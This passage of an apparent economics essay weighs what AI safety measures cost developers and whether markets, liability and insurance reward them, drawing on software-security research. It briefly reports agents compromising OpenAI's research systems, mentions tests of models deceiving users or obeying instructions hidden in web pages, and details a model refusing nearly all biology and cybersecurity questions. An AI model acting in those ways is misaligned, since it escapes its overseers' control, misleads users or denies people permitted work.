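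The average hides large differences between customers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the diverted questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th. Vals also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A law firm might never notice these safeguards, but a biotechnology company that paid for Fable 5 could find Opus 4.8 answering most of its questions.

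Some would-be users also stayed away because Anthropic would have retained their data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the test's secret questions for 30 days.

Losing even a few customers can cost more than the computing that safeguards require. If Fable's safeguards drove away 1% of the example company's $47 billion in sales, the company would lose $470 million in revenue and save about $100 million on inference. The net loss of $370 million would be almost four times the yearly cost of running the 2026 classifiers. The 1% is only an assumption, and diverted customers who settle for Opus 4.8 would still pay something. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic has since made the safeguards on cybersecurity less intrusive in a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

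### Development, security and delay

The computing for alignment training was once a minor expense. By the InstructGPT paper's figures, alignment training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI had used for GPT-3's original training. Leike's estimate of 5–20% was higher because it also covered researchers and the people who rated answers.

No comparably solid figure exists for how much of an AI company's staff, budget or computing power goes to safety today. This is partly because it is hard to decide what to count, since a researcher who makes a model more honest is also improving the product. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received it, so the promise can't be used to measure what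 OpenAI spent. Gan's figure of 5% of computing power was only an assumption.

Security is harder to price because much of the burden is inconvenience. A model's weights are the parameters it has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, describes five levels of protection. The highest should stop most attacks by the most capable governments, even when they give the theft top priority. RAND judged that AI companies could not yet reach this level and would need help from national security agencies. Companies would have to keep the weights on isolated networks, restrict which people and programs can access them, and develop hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights.

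RAND also recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the only connection out of the building carries a megabyte per second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. But a company serving millions of people needs a much faster connection, and its researchers want to move models around freely, so it has to restrict that movement somewhat or pay for separate secure systems.

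OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of how much safety measures slow development. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it moved Astra into more secure computing environments after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the week that followed, the number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI therefore shifted some of the computing power to other models, and mostly gave up progress on its best one. One week is too short to show how much of the slowdown would have lasted.

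The cost of delaying a model's release depends on what the model would have earned in that time. If a new model would bring in $100 million a week in extra profit, a two-week delay costs $200 million, twice the yearly cost of running the 2026 classifiers in the earlier example.

### Which costs research can lower

People who argue for a negative alignment tax hope that research will make safety profitable in itself. InstructGPT's more truthful answers fit this idea well, because users want the truth. The evidence is weaker for safety training in the narrower sense, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The creators of the long-reasoning data that Huang and colleagues used had reported that training on it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their own tests. Niu and colleagues' method raised one model's score on olympiad problems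 by 1.2 points, which is too small a gain to persuade a company to adopt safety training for that reason.

Researchers have been better at bringing safety costs close to zero than at pushing them below zero. Under competition, a cost near zero may be nearly as good. A firm that would save only 0.2% of revenue by dropping its classifiers will keep them if they win it a few cautious clients or spare it a modest expected fine. The cost of the classifiers fell partly because the expensive version was hard to deploy, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce it.

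Sales lost to refusals are harder to recover. Better classifiers can stop blocking chemistry homework by mistake, but attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, so the company also has to find out who is asking. Anthropic does this by giving vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. This recovers some of the lost sales, but it requires checking each applicant and does little for small firms or independent researchers who can't get approved.

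The delay from safety testing doesn't reliably fall either. Automated tests are faster than human ones, but a more capable model can do more kinds of damage, and someone has to test for each kind. More capable models also need broader safeguards. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by the time of Fable 5 it was no longer certain that this was enough. Each safeguard has become cheaper to run, but stronger models need more of them, and together they block more of what customers want to do.

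## Whether software buyers can see security and will pay for it

A safety measure wins customers only if they can tell that it makes the product safer and care enough to choose that product. Software security is a good test of both conditions, because firms have sold secure and insecure products side by side for decades.

### When buyers can't see quality

The earlier lemons example had only two grades of AI assistant. With many grades, the whole market can disappear. Akerlof (1970) showed this with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should be sold, but buyers can't tell one from another. At a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and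 $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. At every lower price, the average car on offer is still worth a quarter less to a buyer than the price, so no car is sold.

Anderson used the same argument in 2001 to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Unlike the owner of a used car, a software maker decides how good its product will be. If buyers pay the same for careful and careless code, the maker saves money by writing careless code. Office politics makes this worse. Anderson noted that managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired when something goes wrong.

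Akerlof also described the usual remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from that company again. Both depend on buyers finding out how good the product was. A driver notices when a car breaks down, but a company may never discover that an intruder copied its files, or which program let the intruder in. Software licences also usually disclaim responsibility for such losses, which leaves the risk with the buyer.

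The lemons argument assumes that sellers know how good their products are. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post replying to Anderson, argues that sellers of security know as little as buyers do, and calls the result a "Market for Silver Bullets". If so, making sellers disclose what they know won't help much until somebody tests the products. This objection probably applies even more to AI, since developers are often surprised by what their own models do.

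### What people say they would pay

Buyers might still want security if they could see it. In *What is security worth to consumers?*, Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020) asked 971 people in the UK how much extra they would pay for a more secure version of one internet-connected device. Half the versions of the question promised 50% fewer security incidents, and the other half 90% fewer.

| Device | Usual price | Average extra payment | Share of price |
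|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi router | £40 | £25 | 63% |
| Security camera | £160 | £64 | 40% |
| Smart watch | £230 | £73 | 32% |
| Thermostat | £180 | £50 | 28% |
| Smart TV | £500 | £69 | 14% |

These are large premiums, but people offered a 90% reduction weren't willing to pay significantly more than those offered 50%. Blythe and colleagues suggested that the sample was too small to detect a difference, or that people couldn't judge the improvement without knowing the original risk. If the second explanation is right, a manufacturer has little reason to offer more than the cheaper improvement. Suppose halving the incidents costs £5 per router and cutting them by 90% costs £20. If buyers pay £25 extra for either, the manufacturer makes an extra £20 on the weaker version and £5 on the stronger one.

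The answers also depended on what people had just been thinking about. Those who had first ranked a list of security features offered £78 extra for a secure camera, compared with £53 from those who hadn't.

People can overstate what they would pay for security when they aren't spending anything. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (IoT, the Internet of Things, means connected devices), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this bias in a study of 180 Americans. They told participants that they could earn a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 device, which didn't exist. Participants then filled in a table of choices, such as one between a $35 coupon for a version without security updates and a $20 coupon for a version with automatic ones. Anyone who took the $20 coupon valued the updates at $15 or more. The researchers said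 they would pick one row at random and honour the choice, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully.

In the second part of the study, 50 participants compared smart speakers with different labels. They were willing to pay about $34 more for a speaker with the best security and privacy label than for one with no label, and about $38 more than for one with the worst label. These premiums are more than half the price of the speaker, so the participants seem to want security enough to pay for it. But they were already interested in buying a speaker, and the researchers showed them the labels directly and kept only those who understood every term.

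Even then, buyers didn't always want what a security expert would recommend. In the first part of the study, participants agreed that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a code or other proof as well as a password, was safer than a password alone. But they wouldn't pay more for it, mainly because they found it a nuisance. Almost a third of those comparing manual with automatic updates preferred manual ones, often because they wanted control or distrusted the manufacturer.

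### What people buy

Customers in a shop compare prices, pictures and star ratings. Nobody asks them to think about security, and they may find no information about it. This probably explains much of the gap between what people tell researchers and what they do.

Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, obtained sales figures for 385 cameras, printers, speakers and watches from a leading Dutch online shop. They matched these with security and privacy ratings from the Netherlands' main consumer association, which has laboratories test each device. In a simple comparison, secure devices sold no better than insecure ones. Customers' star ratings didn't follow the association's security ratings either, so shoppers couldn't judge security by the stars.

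The result changed when the researchers adjusted for factors such as price, overall quality and the number of reviews. A security score 1.5 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, was then associated with 56% higher sales. The link was strongest for cheap devices and faded as the price rose. This is weak evidence that safety sells. The number of reviews was so closely tied to sales that the researchers proposed using it as a substitute for sales figures. Because reviews are partly a result of sales, adjusting for them can create a false link between security and sales or hide a real one. Good manufacturers may also be better at both security and marketing. The researchers don't claim that security caused the extra sales.

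If customers rewarded security strongly, device security should have improved over the years. *Time Will Tell* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026) examines this using consumer-association tests of 428 devices that 23 manufacturers released between 2014 and 2024. Ratings showed no trend for cameras and smart speakers, and they fell for printers. Some manufacturers added basic features such as software updates, dropped them from a later model and then brought them back. A company would be unlikely to do this if it believed that updates sold its products.

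Camera security was better than the flat trend suggests. Nine of the 14 camera makers started with high ratings and kept them, averaging 8.3 out of 10, and two that started low improved steadily. A manufacturer's age and experience predicted good security better than the device's price did. This gives some support to Akerlof's point about brands, since a cautious shopper would do better to choose an established manufacturer than to trust a high price.

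### Labels and seals

A label is the obvious way to show buyers how secure a product is. Singapore introduced a four-level label for connected devices in 2020. Manufacturers themselves declare that their products meet the lower two levels, while independent laboratories test products for the upper two. The scheme is voluntary for most devices but compulsory for Wi-Fi routers. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a label the White House launched in January 2025, is voluntary. In April 2024, the UK instead banned easily guessed default passwords and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates.

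In the experiment with speakers, participants would pay about $23 more for a speaker with no label than for one with the worst label. In theory, buyers should assume the worst about an unlabelled product, since a manufacturer with something good to report would report it, but 15 of the 50 participants said they would assume that an unlabelled speaker was much like others on the market. When labels are voluntary, a careless manufacturer can therefore charge more by leaving the label off. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) reports that Emami-Naeini recommended compulsory labels for this reason.

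Requiring disclosure works only if shops show the information to buyers. In 2020, after pressure from the Dutch government, online sellers agreed to show how long each smart device would receive updates. Three years later, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues found 417 listings for devices sold on both Amazon's Dutch site and the other large shop. Only 18 (4.3%) had complete information on both sites, and the two sites disagreed on all 18. One Amazon listing gave 1 January 2099 as the date updates would end. On the other shop's site, devices with complete information sold 69% better after similar adjustments, though it is again unclear why.

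A seal can mislead people into trusting less trustworthy sites. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared websites that carried a privacy seal sold by the company TRUSTe with others in a sample of more than 500,000. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

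The likely cause is adverse selection, in which the worst sites have the most reason to apply. Suppose a seal costs $2,000 a year. A famous shop that customers already trust gains only $1,000 from it, while an unknown, slightly dishonest site gains $10,000. If the certifier hardly checks, only the dishonest site buys the seal. A stricter check can prevent this by rejecting that site. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* found that a rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did slightly better.

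TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and every site had to make changes before getting one. Its seal also covered how a site handled personal data, which isn't quite what SiteAdvisor measured, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. These are fair reasons for some caution about the finding, but in 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped its promised yearly checks more than 1,000 times.

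### When a flaw becomes public

Buyers who can't see security in advance may still react when a product turns out to be insecure. Investors try to predict that reaction, so the change in a vendor's share price gives a rough measure of its private loss. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) compared vendors' share prices after reports of a security flaw with the prices expected without those reports. If a vendor's shares usually move with the market, but rise only 0.4% after a flaw is reported on a day when the market rises 1%, the estimated loss is 0.6% of the vendor's market value.

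That was in fact the average loss, or $0.86 billion per announcement. The shares fell further when the flaw was severe, exposed confidential data or did not yet have a patch.

The two averages imply that a typical vendor in the study was worth about $140 billion, so the average dollar loss mostly reflects giant companies. At 0.6%, a vendor worth $100 million would lose only $600,000. Share prices often move by more than 0.6% on an ordinary day, even for giant companies. Telang and Wattal also took their cases from leading newspapers and industry sources, so their sample probably leaves out many flaws that nobody noticed.

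The loss gives vendors a reason to have fewer flaws become public, which they can achieve by writing better code or by discouraging people from looking for flaws. The larger fall for unpatched flaws is more useful because it gives vendors a reason to have a fix ready.

### Why business buyers may differ

A company signing a $1 million software contract can spend $20,000, or 2% of the price, on security checks, whereas a person buying a $60 speaker won't pay an expert to inspect it. Large companies send suppliers long security questionnaires, ask for auditors' reports and sometimes hire people to attack the product before they buy it. They can also write security duties into the contract, with compensation if the supplier breaks them, which is a guarantee that ordinary software licences exclude. Because they renew contracts every year or so, a supplier that disappoints them could lose the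 next renewal.

This makes Daniela Amodei's claim about Anthropic's corporate customers more plausible than the evidence from consumers would suggest. But business buyers have weaknesses too. A survey discussed by Financial Cryptography found that nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Buyers who can't judge their own company's controls will struggle to judge a supplier's. A questionnaire mostly records what the supplier says about itself. It also protects the manager who sent it, who can point to the completed form after a breach, just as a manager can point to having bought from a big name.

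### What an AI buyer can see

Buyers of AI can observe some failures directly. A law firm can test a model on 500 questions from its old cases and count the invented citations. A trial like this catches common errors but usually misses rare ones. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 500 has only about a 5% chance of revealing it. A firm that then uses the model for a million tasks a year should expect about 100 such mistakes annually.

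For rarer failures, buyers have to rely on other people's tests. When the leading developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long document describing how they tested the model and what they found. Some of the results matter to any customer, such as how often the model deceives its user or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Others concern whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, concentrate on dangers of this second kind. Developers choose most of the tests on their system cards and design many of them, which makes it hard to compare cards from different companies.

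The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index to make the comparison easier. A panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling far more capable systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI came top of eight companies with a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety, meaning preventing a catastrophe for humanity. The grades help journalists and job applicants compare companies. They are less useful to a hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes, because they apply to the whole company and depend heavily on dangers that have little to do with the hospital's own risk.

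Certificates have the opposite problem, since they cover matters that directly concern the buyer but provide little information about the model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires a company to have procedures for managing AI risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. An auditor paid by the company checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but the certificate sets no limit on how often the model may fail.

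| Signal | Who checks | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on the buyer's own tasks | The buyer | Common errors that hurt the buyer |
| Security audit | An auditor the supplier pays | Protection of the buyer's data |
| System card | Mostly the developer | Harm to buyers and to others |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Outside evaluators | Harm to others |
| AI Safety Index | A panel of experts | Mostly harm to others |
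| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor the company pays | The company's procedures |

Like the makers of smart speakers, AI developers are tempted to stay silent, because a company that publishes an embarrassing test result can look worse than a rival that published nothing. The transparency reports required by California's SB 53 reduce the advantage of staying silent, much as a compulsory label would, although developers keep considerable freedom over which tests to run.

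Better information would mainly help with failures that hurt the customer. A bank that could see that one model leaks data half as often as another would have a good reason to pay more for it. But apart from some protection for its reputation, the bank would gain almost nothing by choosing a model that was better at refusing to help with biological weapons.

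## Who bears the harm from insecure software and unsafe AI

A firm may pay for a safeguard that no customer asks for if it expects to bear enough of the damage itself. Economists have calculated how much a company would spend for this reason on protecting its own data.

### How much a firm spends to protect itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company with something worth protecting, such as a customer list. Without extra security, an attack would succeed with probability v. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If L is the loss from a successful attack times the chance that anyone attacks, the company's net gain from security is

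[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that it should spend less than 37% (1/e) of vL, the loss it would expect without security. If that loss is $1 million, the company should spend at most $370,000, and usually much less. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still recommends the figure to executives as a benchmark for security budgets.

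The ceiling depends on security spending having smoothly diminishing returns. If one $500,000 system would stop every attack and nothing cheaper helped, a company that expected to lose $640,000 to attacks should buy it, spending 78% of its expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may do best to spend nothing on protecting its most vulnerable data. In one of their two families of formulas, spending z dollars on security lowers the chance of a breach from v to v raised to the power 1 + z/100,000, where 100,000 is an example value. If a breach would cost $1 million, the company should spend about $179,000 when v is 50% but nothing when v is 95%, because at 95% the first dollar would prevent only 49 cents of expected loss. By the same logic, an AI company that can't keep its model weights from the most capable governments may see little point in paying to make the theft slightly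 harder.

The other family includes the curve 0.64/(1 + z/100,000). Tsoy uses the same family for accidents with AI chatbots, with training examples in place of dollars. Suppose this curve gives a firm's chance of a breach, which would cost the firm $1 million and outsiders another $3 million. Counting only its private loss, the firm minimises

z + 640,000/(1 + z/100,000)

The minimum is where (1 + z/100,000)² = 6.4, so z is about $153,000. If the firm counted the full $4 million, the 6.4 would become 25.6 and the right spending would be about $406,000.

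| | Firm counts only its private loss | Firm counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $153,000 | $406,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 25% | 13% |
| Expected loss to the firm | $253,000 | $126,000 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $759,000 | $379,000 |

The additional $253,000 of security would save outsiders $379,000 but save the firm only about $126,000, so the firm doesn't spend it.

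This calculation doesn't depend on competition. Gordon and Loeb left out advantages such as reaching the market first, and a monopolist facing the same losses would also spend $153,000. Competition makes it harder for a firm to spend more voluntarily. A firm that spent the full $406,000 would be about $126,000 worse off than a rival that spent $153,000, even after counting its own smaller losses from breaches.

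In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to externalities. They showed that counting outsiders' losses raises the right level of spending by at most 37% of their expected loss without security. In the example that loss is $1.92 million, so the increase can't exceed about $710,000, and the actual increase is well below that. But if outsiders stood to lose $300 million instead of $3 million, the right level of spending would be about $4.3 million, 28 times what the firm would choose.

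### What breaches cost the firms that suffer them

A breach usually costs the breached company little. Sasha Romanosky of RAND analysed about 12,000 cyber incidents and found that a typical breach cost an American company about $200,000, roughly its annual spending on information security (*Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses*, 2016). Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. Schneier concluded in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016) that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

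The typical breach is a poor guide to the right security budget, though, because a few breaches are enormous. Romanosky found that a data breach had a median cost of about $170,000 but an average cost of almost $6 million. Suppose an unprotected company has a 10% chance of a breach each year. If every breach cost $200,000, Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending would be $7,400, and a $200,000 budget would look far too high. If breaches cost $6 million on average, the ceiling would be $222,000 and the same budget would look sensible. So Romanosky's figures don't show that companies spend too little for their own good, and they leave out most of what breaches cost other people.

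Kamiya, Kang and colleagues reported in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021) that shareholders lost much more than the out-of-pocket costs of an attack. An earlier version, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), found that the average company lost 1.1% of its market value after a breach of customers' personal data, about twice the fall that Telang and Wattal found for software vendors after reports of a flaw. Sales also grew more slowly afterwards at large companies and retailers.

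These losses seem to influence managers, since the companies cut chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management. But attacks that didn't expose consumers' financial information had little effect on the companies they hit. This roughly fits the idea that firms lose money mainly from harm that their own customers notice, although the other attacks may have done less damage.

### How NotPetya spread along supply chains

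In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malicious code, later named NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The code wiped computers across Ukraine and spread through the networks of multinationals, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

In *Pirates without Borders*, Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva compared customers of the companies that NotPetya hit with similar businesses whose suppliers were not hit. The companies hit directly reported losses of about $1.8 billion. The researchers estimate that those companies' customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

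If the firm in the earlier example had a private loss of $1 million and an outside loss of $4 million, it would still spend $153,000 when the right amount was $466,000. The companies hit bore some of the outside loss themselves, because customers moved to other suppliers. The maker of M.E.Doc could bear hardly any of it, because it was a small family-run business that could never have paid billions of dollars. The head of Ukraine's cyber police said the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security.

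### Why CrowdStrike kept its customers

Unlike M.E.Doc's small maker, whose victims were mostly strangers, CrowdStrike is a large security company that hurt its own customers. In July 2024, a faulty update to its software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that.

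Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million, under 2% of Delta's claim. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to continue, including a claim of gross negligence, to which the limit might not apply.

Customers could also have punished CrowdStrike by leaving. Investors seem to have expected this, because its shares lost more than a third of their value, or roughly $30 billion, in about two weeks. That loss was several times the estimated damage to large customers. But CrowdStrike later reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. It had offered customers free products and flexible terms, which cost it tens of millions of dollars in revenue. By late November, the shares were back at their price from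 before the outage.

Replacing a security program on every computer in an airline is slow and risky, and CrowdStrike had improved how it tested and released updates, so customers may have been sensible to stay. Still, harm to customers should be the easiest kind to make a vendor pay for, and CrowdStrike paid for only a small part of it. Executives at other companies who watched CrowdStrike's share price that August had good reason to test their updates more carefully, but they had less reason by December, after the price had recovered.

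### What estimates of underinvestment leave out

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) says externalities may cause underinvestment in security, and estimates that this activity cost the economy $57–109 billion in 2016.

That total doesn't measure underinvestment. In the worked example, the firm and outsiders still expect to lose about $506,000 between them after the firm spends the ideal $406,000, because preventing more breaches would cost more than it saved. To measure the shortfall, researchers would have to know how much each additional dollar of security reduces losses, which they can rarely observe. Some breaches also go undetected. The evidence from NotPetya makes it likely that firms spend too little, but it doesn't show how many billions more they should have spent, or whether the money would have stopped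 Russian military hackers.

### Which AI harms return to the developer

Some AI harms do cost the developer money. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The company had downloaded pirated books and agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. The authors could prove which books it had taken, and copyright law sets damages for each work, so even small claims added up.

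Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover, without limit, certain claims against other parties such as customers. This is the reverse of CrowdStrike's contract. A developer that gives such an indemnity has a direct reason to prevent the harm it covers, at least as long as it can pay.

Outsiders have no contract with the developer. Someone hurt in a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used, and would still have to persuade a court that the developer, rather than the attacker, should pay. When another firm has retrained the model or built it into a product, the developer can also blame that firm. Courts have only begun to deal with such cases. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, November 2026) describes new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems. If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will bear more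 of the losses that now fall on outsiders.

Anthropic also has a formal duty to consider harm to outsiders in its decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so it gives little protection to outsiders the company harms.

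Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. It includes people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on AI. The register covers AI in general, and most of these harms have nothing to do with Anthropic. But they illustrate how easily a company's accounts can omit a harm, since the developer doesn't have to pay when a doctor loses a skill.

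### Losses larger than the firm

Even a perfect legal system could only take what a company has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay its victims in full "judgment-proof". According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. Suppose an AI disaster would cost outsiders $1 trillion, and a safeguard would lower its yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard would save outsiders an expected $1 billion a year. A company that could lose only its $131 billion would save an expected $131 million a year, so it wouldn't pay $200 million a year for the safeguard.

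This overstates the problem for the largest companies, because their shareholders also stand to lose the value of the business. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public. If the disaster would wipe that out, the safeguard would save shareholders an expected $1.5 billion a year, so they should be willing to pay for it. Victims would collect only a fraction of the $1.5 trillion, because most of it reflects expected future profits, which the disaster would destroy. The prospect of losing the business can therefore deter a company from causing harm that it could never compensate.

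The deterrent weakens as the possible harm grows. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 cost more than $12 trillion in lost output. If an AI-assisted pandemic cost $10 trillion, Anthropic's shareholders would bear at most 15% of the damage, and the owners of a start-up worth $1 billion would bear at most 0.01%.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because they expected people facing ruin to be more cautious than average losses alone would justify. That seems right for a company's founder. But limited liability gives shareholders less reason to be cautious, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth, whether the damage is $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

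Insurance could in principle correct this. An insurer that took on the whole $1 trillion risk would charge at least the expected loss, or $1 billion a year if the annual chance is 0.1%, and could charge less to developers with better safeguards. Developers would then pay for the danger before any disaster happened. But this works only if the insurer can pay out. Anthropic has warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that insurers may also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

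The warning is plausible. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, held about $715 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers have already limited their exposure to cyberattacks. Several refused to cover the $1.4 billion that Merck said it lost in the NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that it was an act of war. Merck won in court and later settled with the insurers. Lloyd's of London now requires its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies.

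Nuclear power has had the same problem since the 1950s. American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of any larger accident, whoever caused it. The scheme provides about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of what the Fukushima accident cost, which was about $190 billion.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way for courts to act earlier. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage, and the developer's conduct also created a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add $100 million, the expected cost of the disaster. The developer can afford this and would owe it even if the disaster never happened. However, no court knows how to estimate the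 one-in-10,000 figure, and the approach does nothing about dangers that don't cause smaller harms first.

### If one disaster ruined every AI company

A catastrophe might cost AI companies far more than any court could make them pay, because governments might ban their products or customers might abandon AI altogether. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" on the whole industry. On this view, no sensible company would neglect safety, because an accident would destroy its own business along with everyone else's.

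This is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will ignore catastrophic risks, but the threat to the rest of the industry barely changes a company's own incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose five companies are each worth $100 billion, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. If a disaster ruined only the company that caused it, a company that removed its own 1% risk would save itself an expected $1 billion. If any disaster ruined all five, it would save itself slightly less, about $960 million, because a rival might ruin it anyway. It would also save its four rivals a total of about $3.8 billion, but it has no reason to count that, because its rivals' losses are outside losses too.

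Shared risk gives companies a strong reason to care about one another's safety. Each now faces a nearly 5% risk of disaster and can't remove most of it by being careful itself, so it should want common rules or some way to inspect its rivals. American nuclear operators reached this conclusion after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within months. Without such an arrangement, shared risk can even weaken a company's reason to be careful. If its four rivals together had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, removing its own 1% risk would save it only $500 million.

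## Whether more competition has lowered safety in practice

If competition erodes safety, standards should fall when new rivals enter a market. Economists have tested this in several industries, mostly by comparing places or periods with more and fewer rivals. These usually differ in other ways too, which makes the effect of competition hard to isolate. For example, a city has more garages than a village, but it also has different cars.

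### Software patches

Software vendors often build the same flawed code into their products, and each has to release its own patch once the flaw is discovered. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by many vendors with flaws shared by few. Vendors patched sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They also patched sooner when more vendors in other markets had it, so rivalry for customers is probably only part of the reason. Once one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw in the other vendors' products, so those vendors have to hurry.

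The study measures how quickly vendors fix flaws after someone finds them, so it can't show whether competition leads vendors to write safer code to begin with.

*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. Browser makers released patches faster when the market was more concentrated, although the benefit shrank when one company became too dominant. Only a handful of companies make browsers, and the market changed in the years studied largely because Google's Chrome took it over, so it is hard to separate the effect of concentration from Google's own practices.

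The two results needn't conflict. When two vendors have the same flaw, a business customer can see which one has fixed it, but hardly any browser user knows how long a patch took.

### Garages that test emissions

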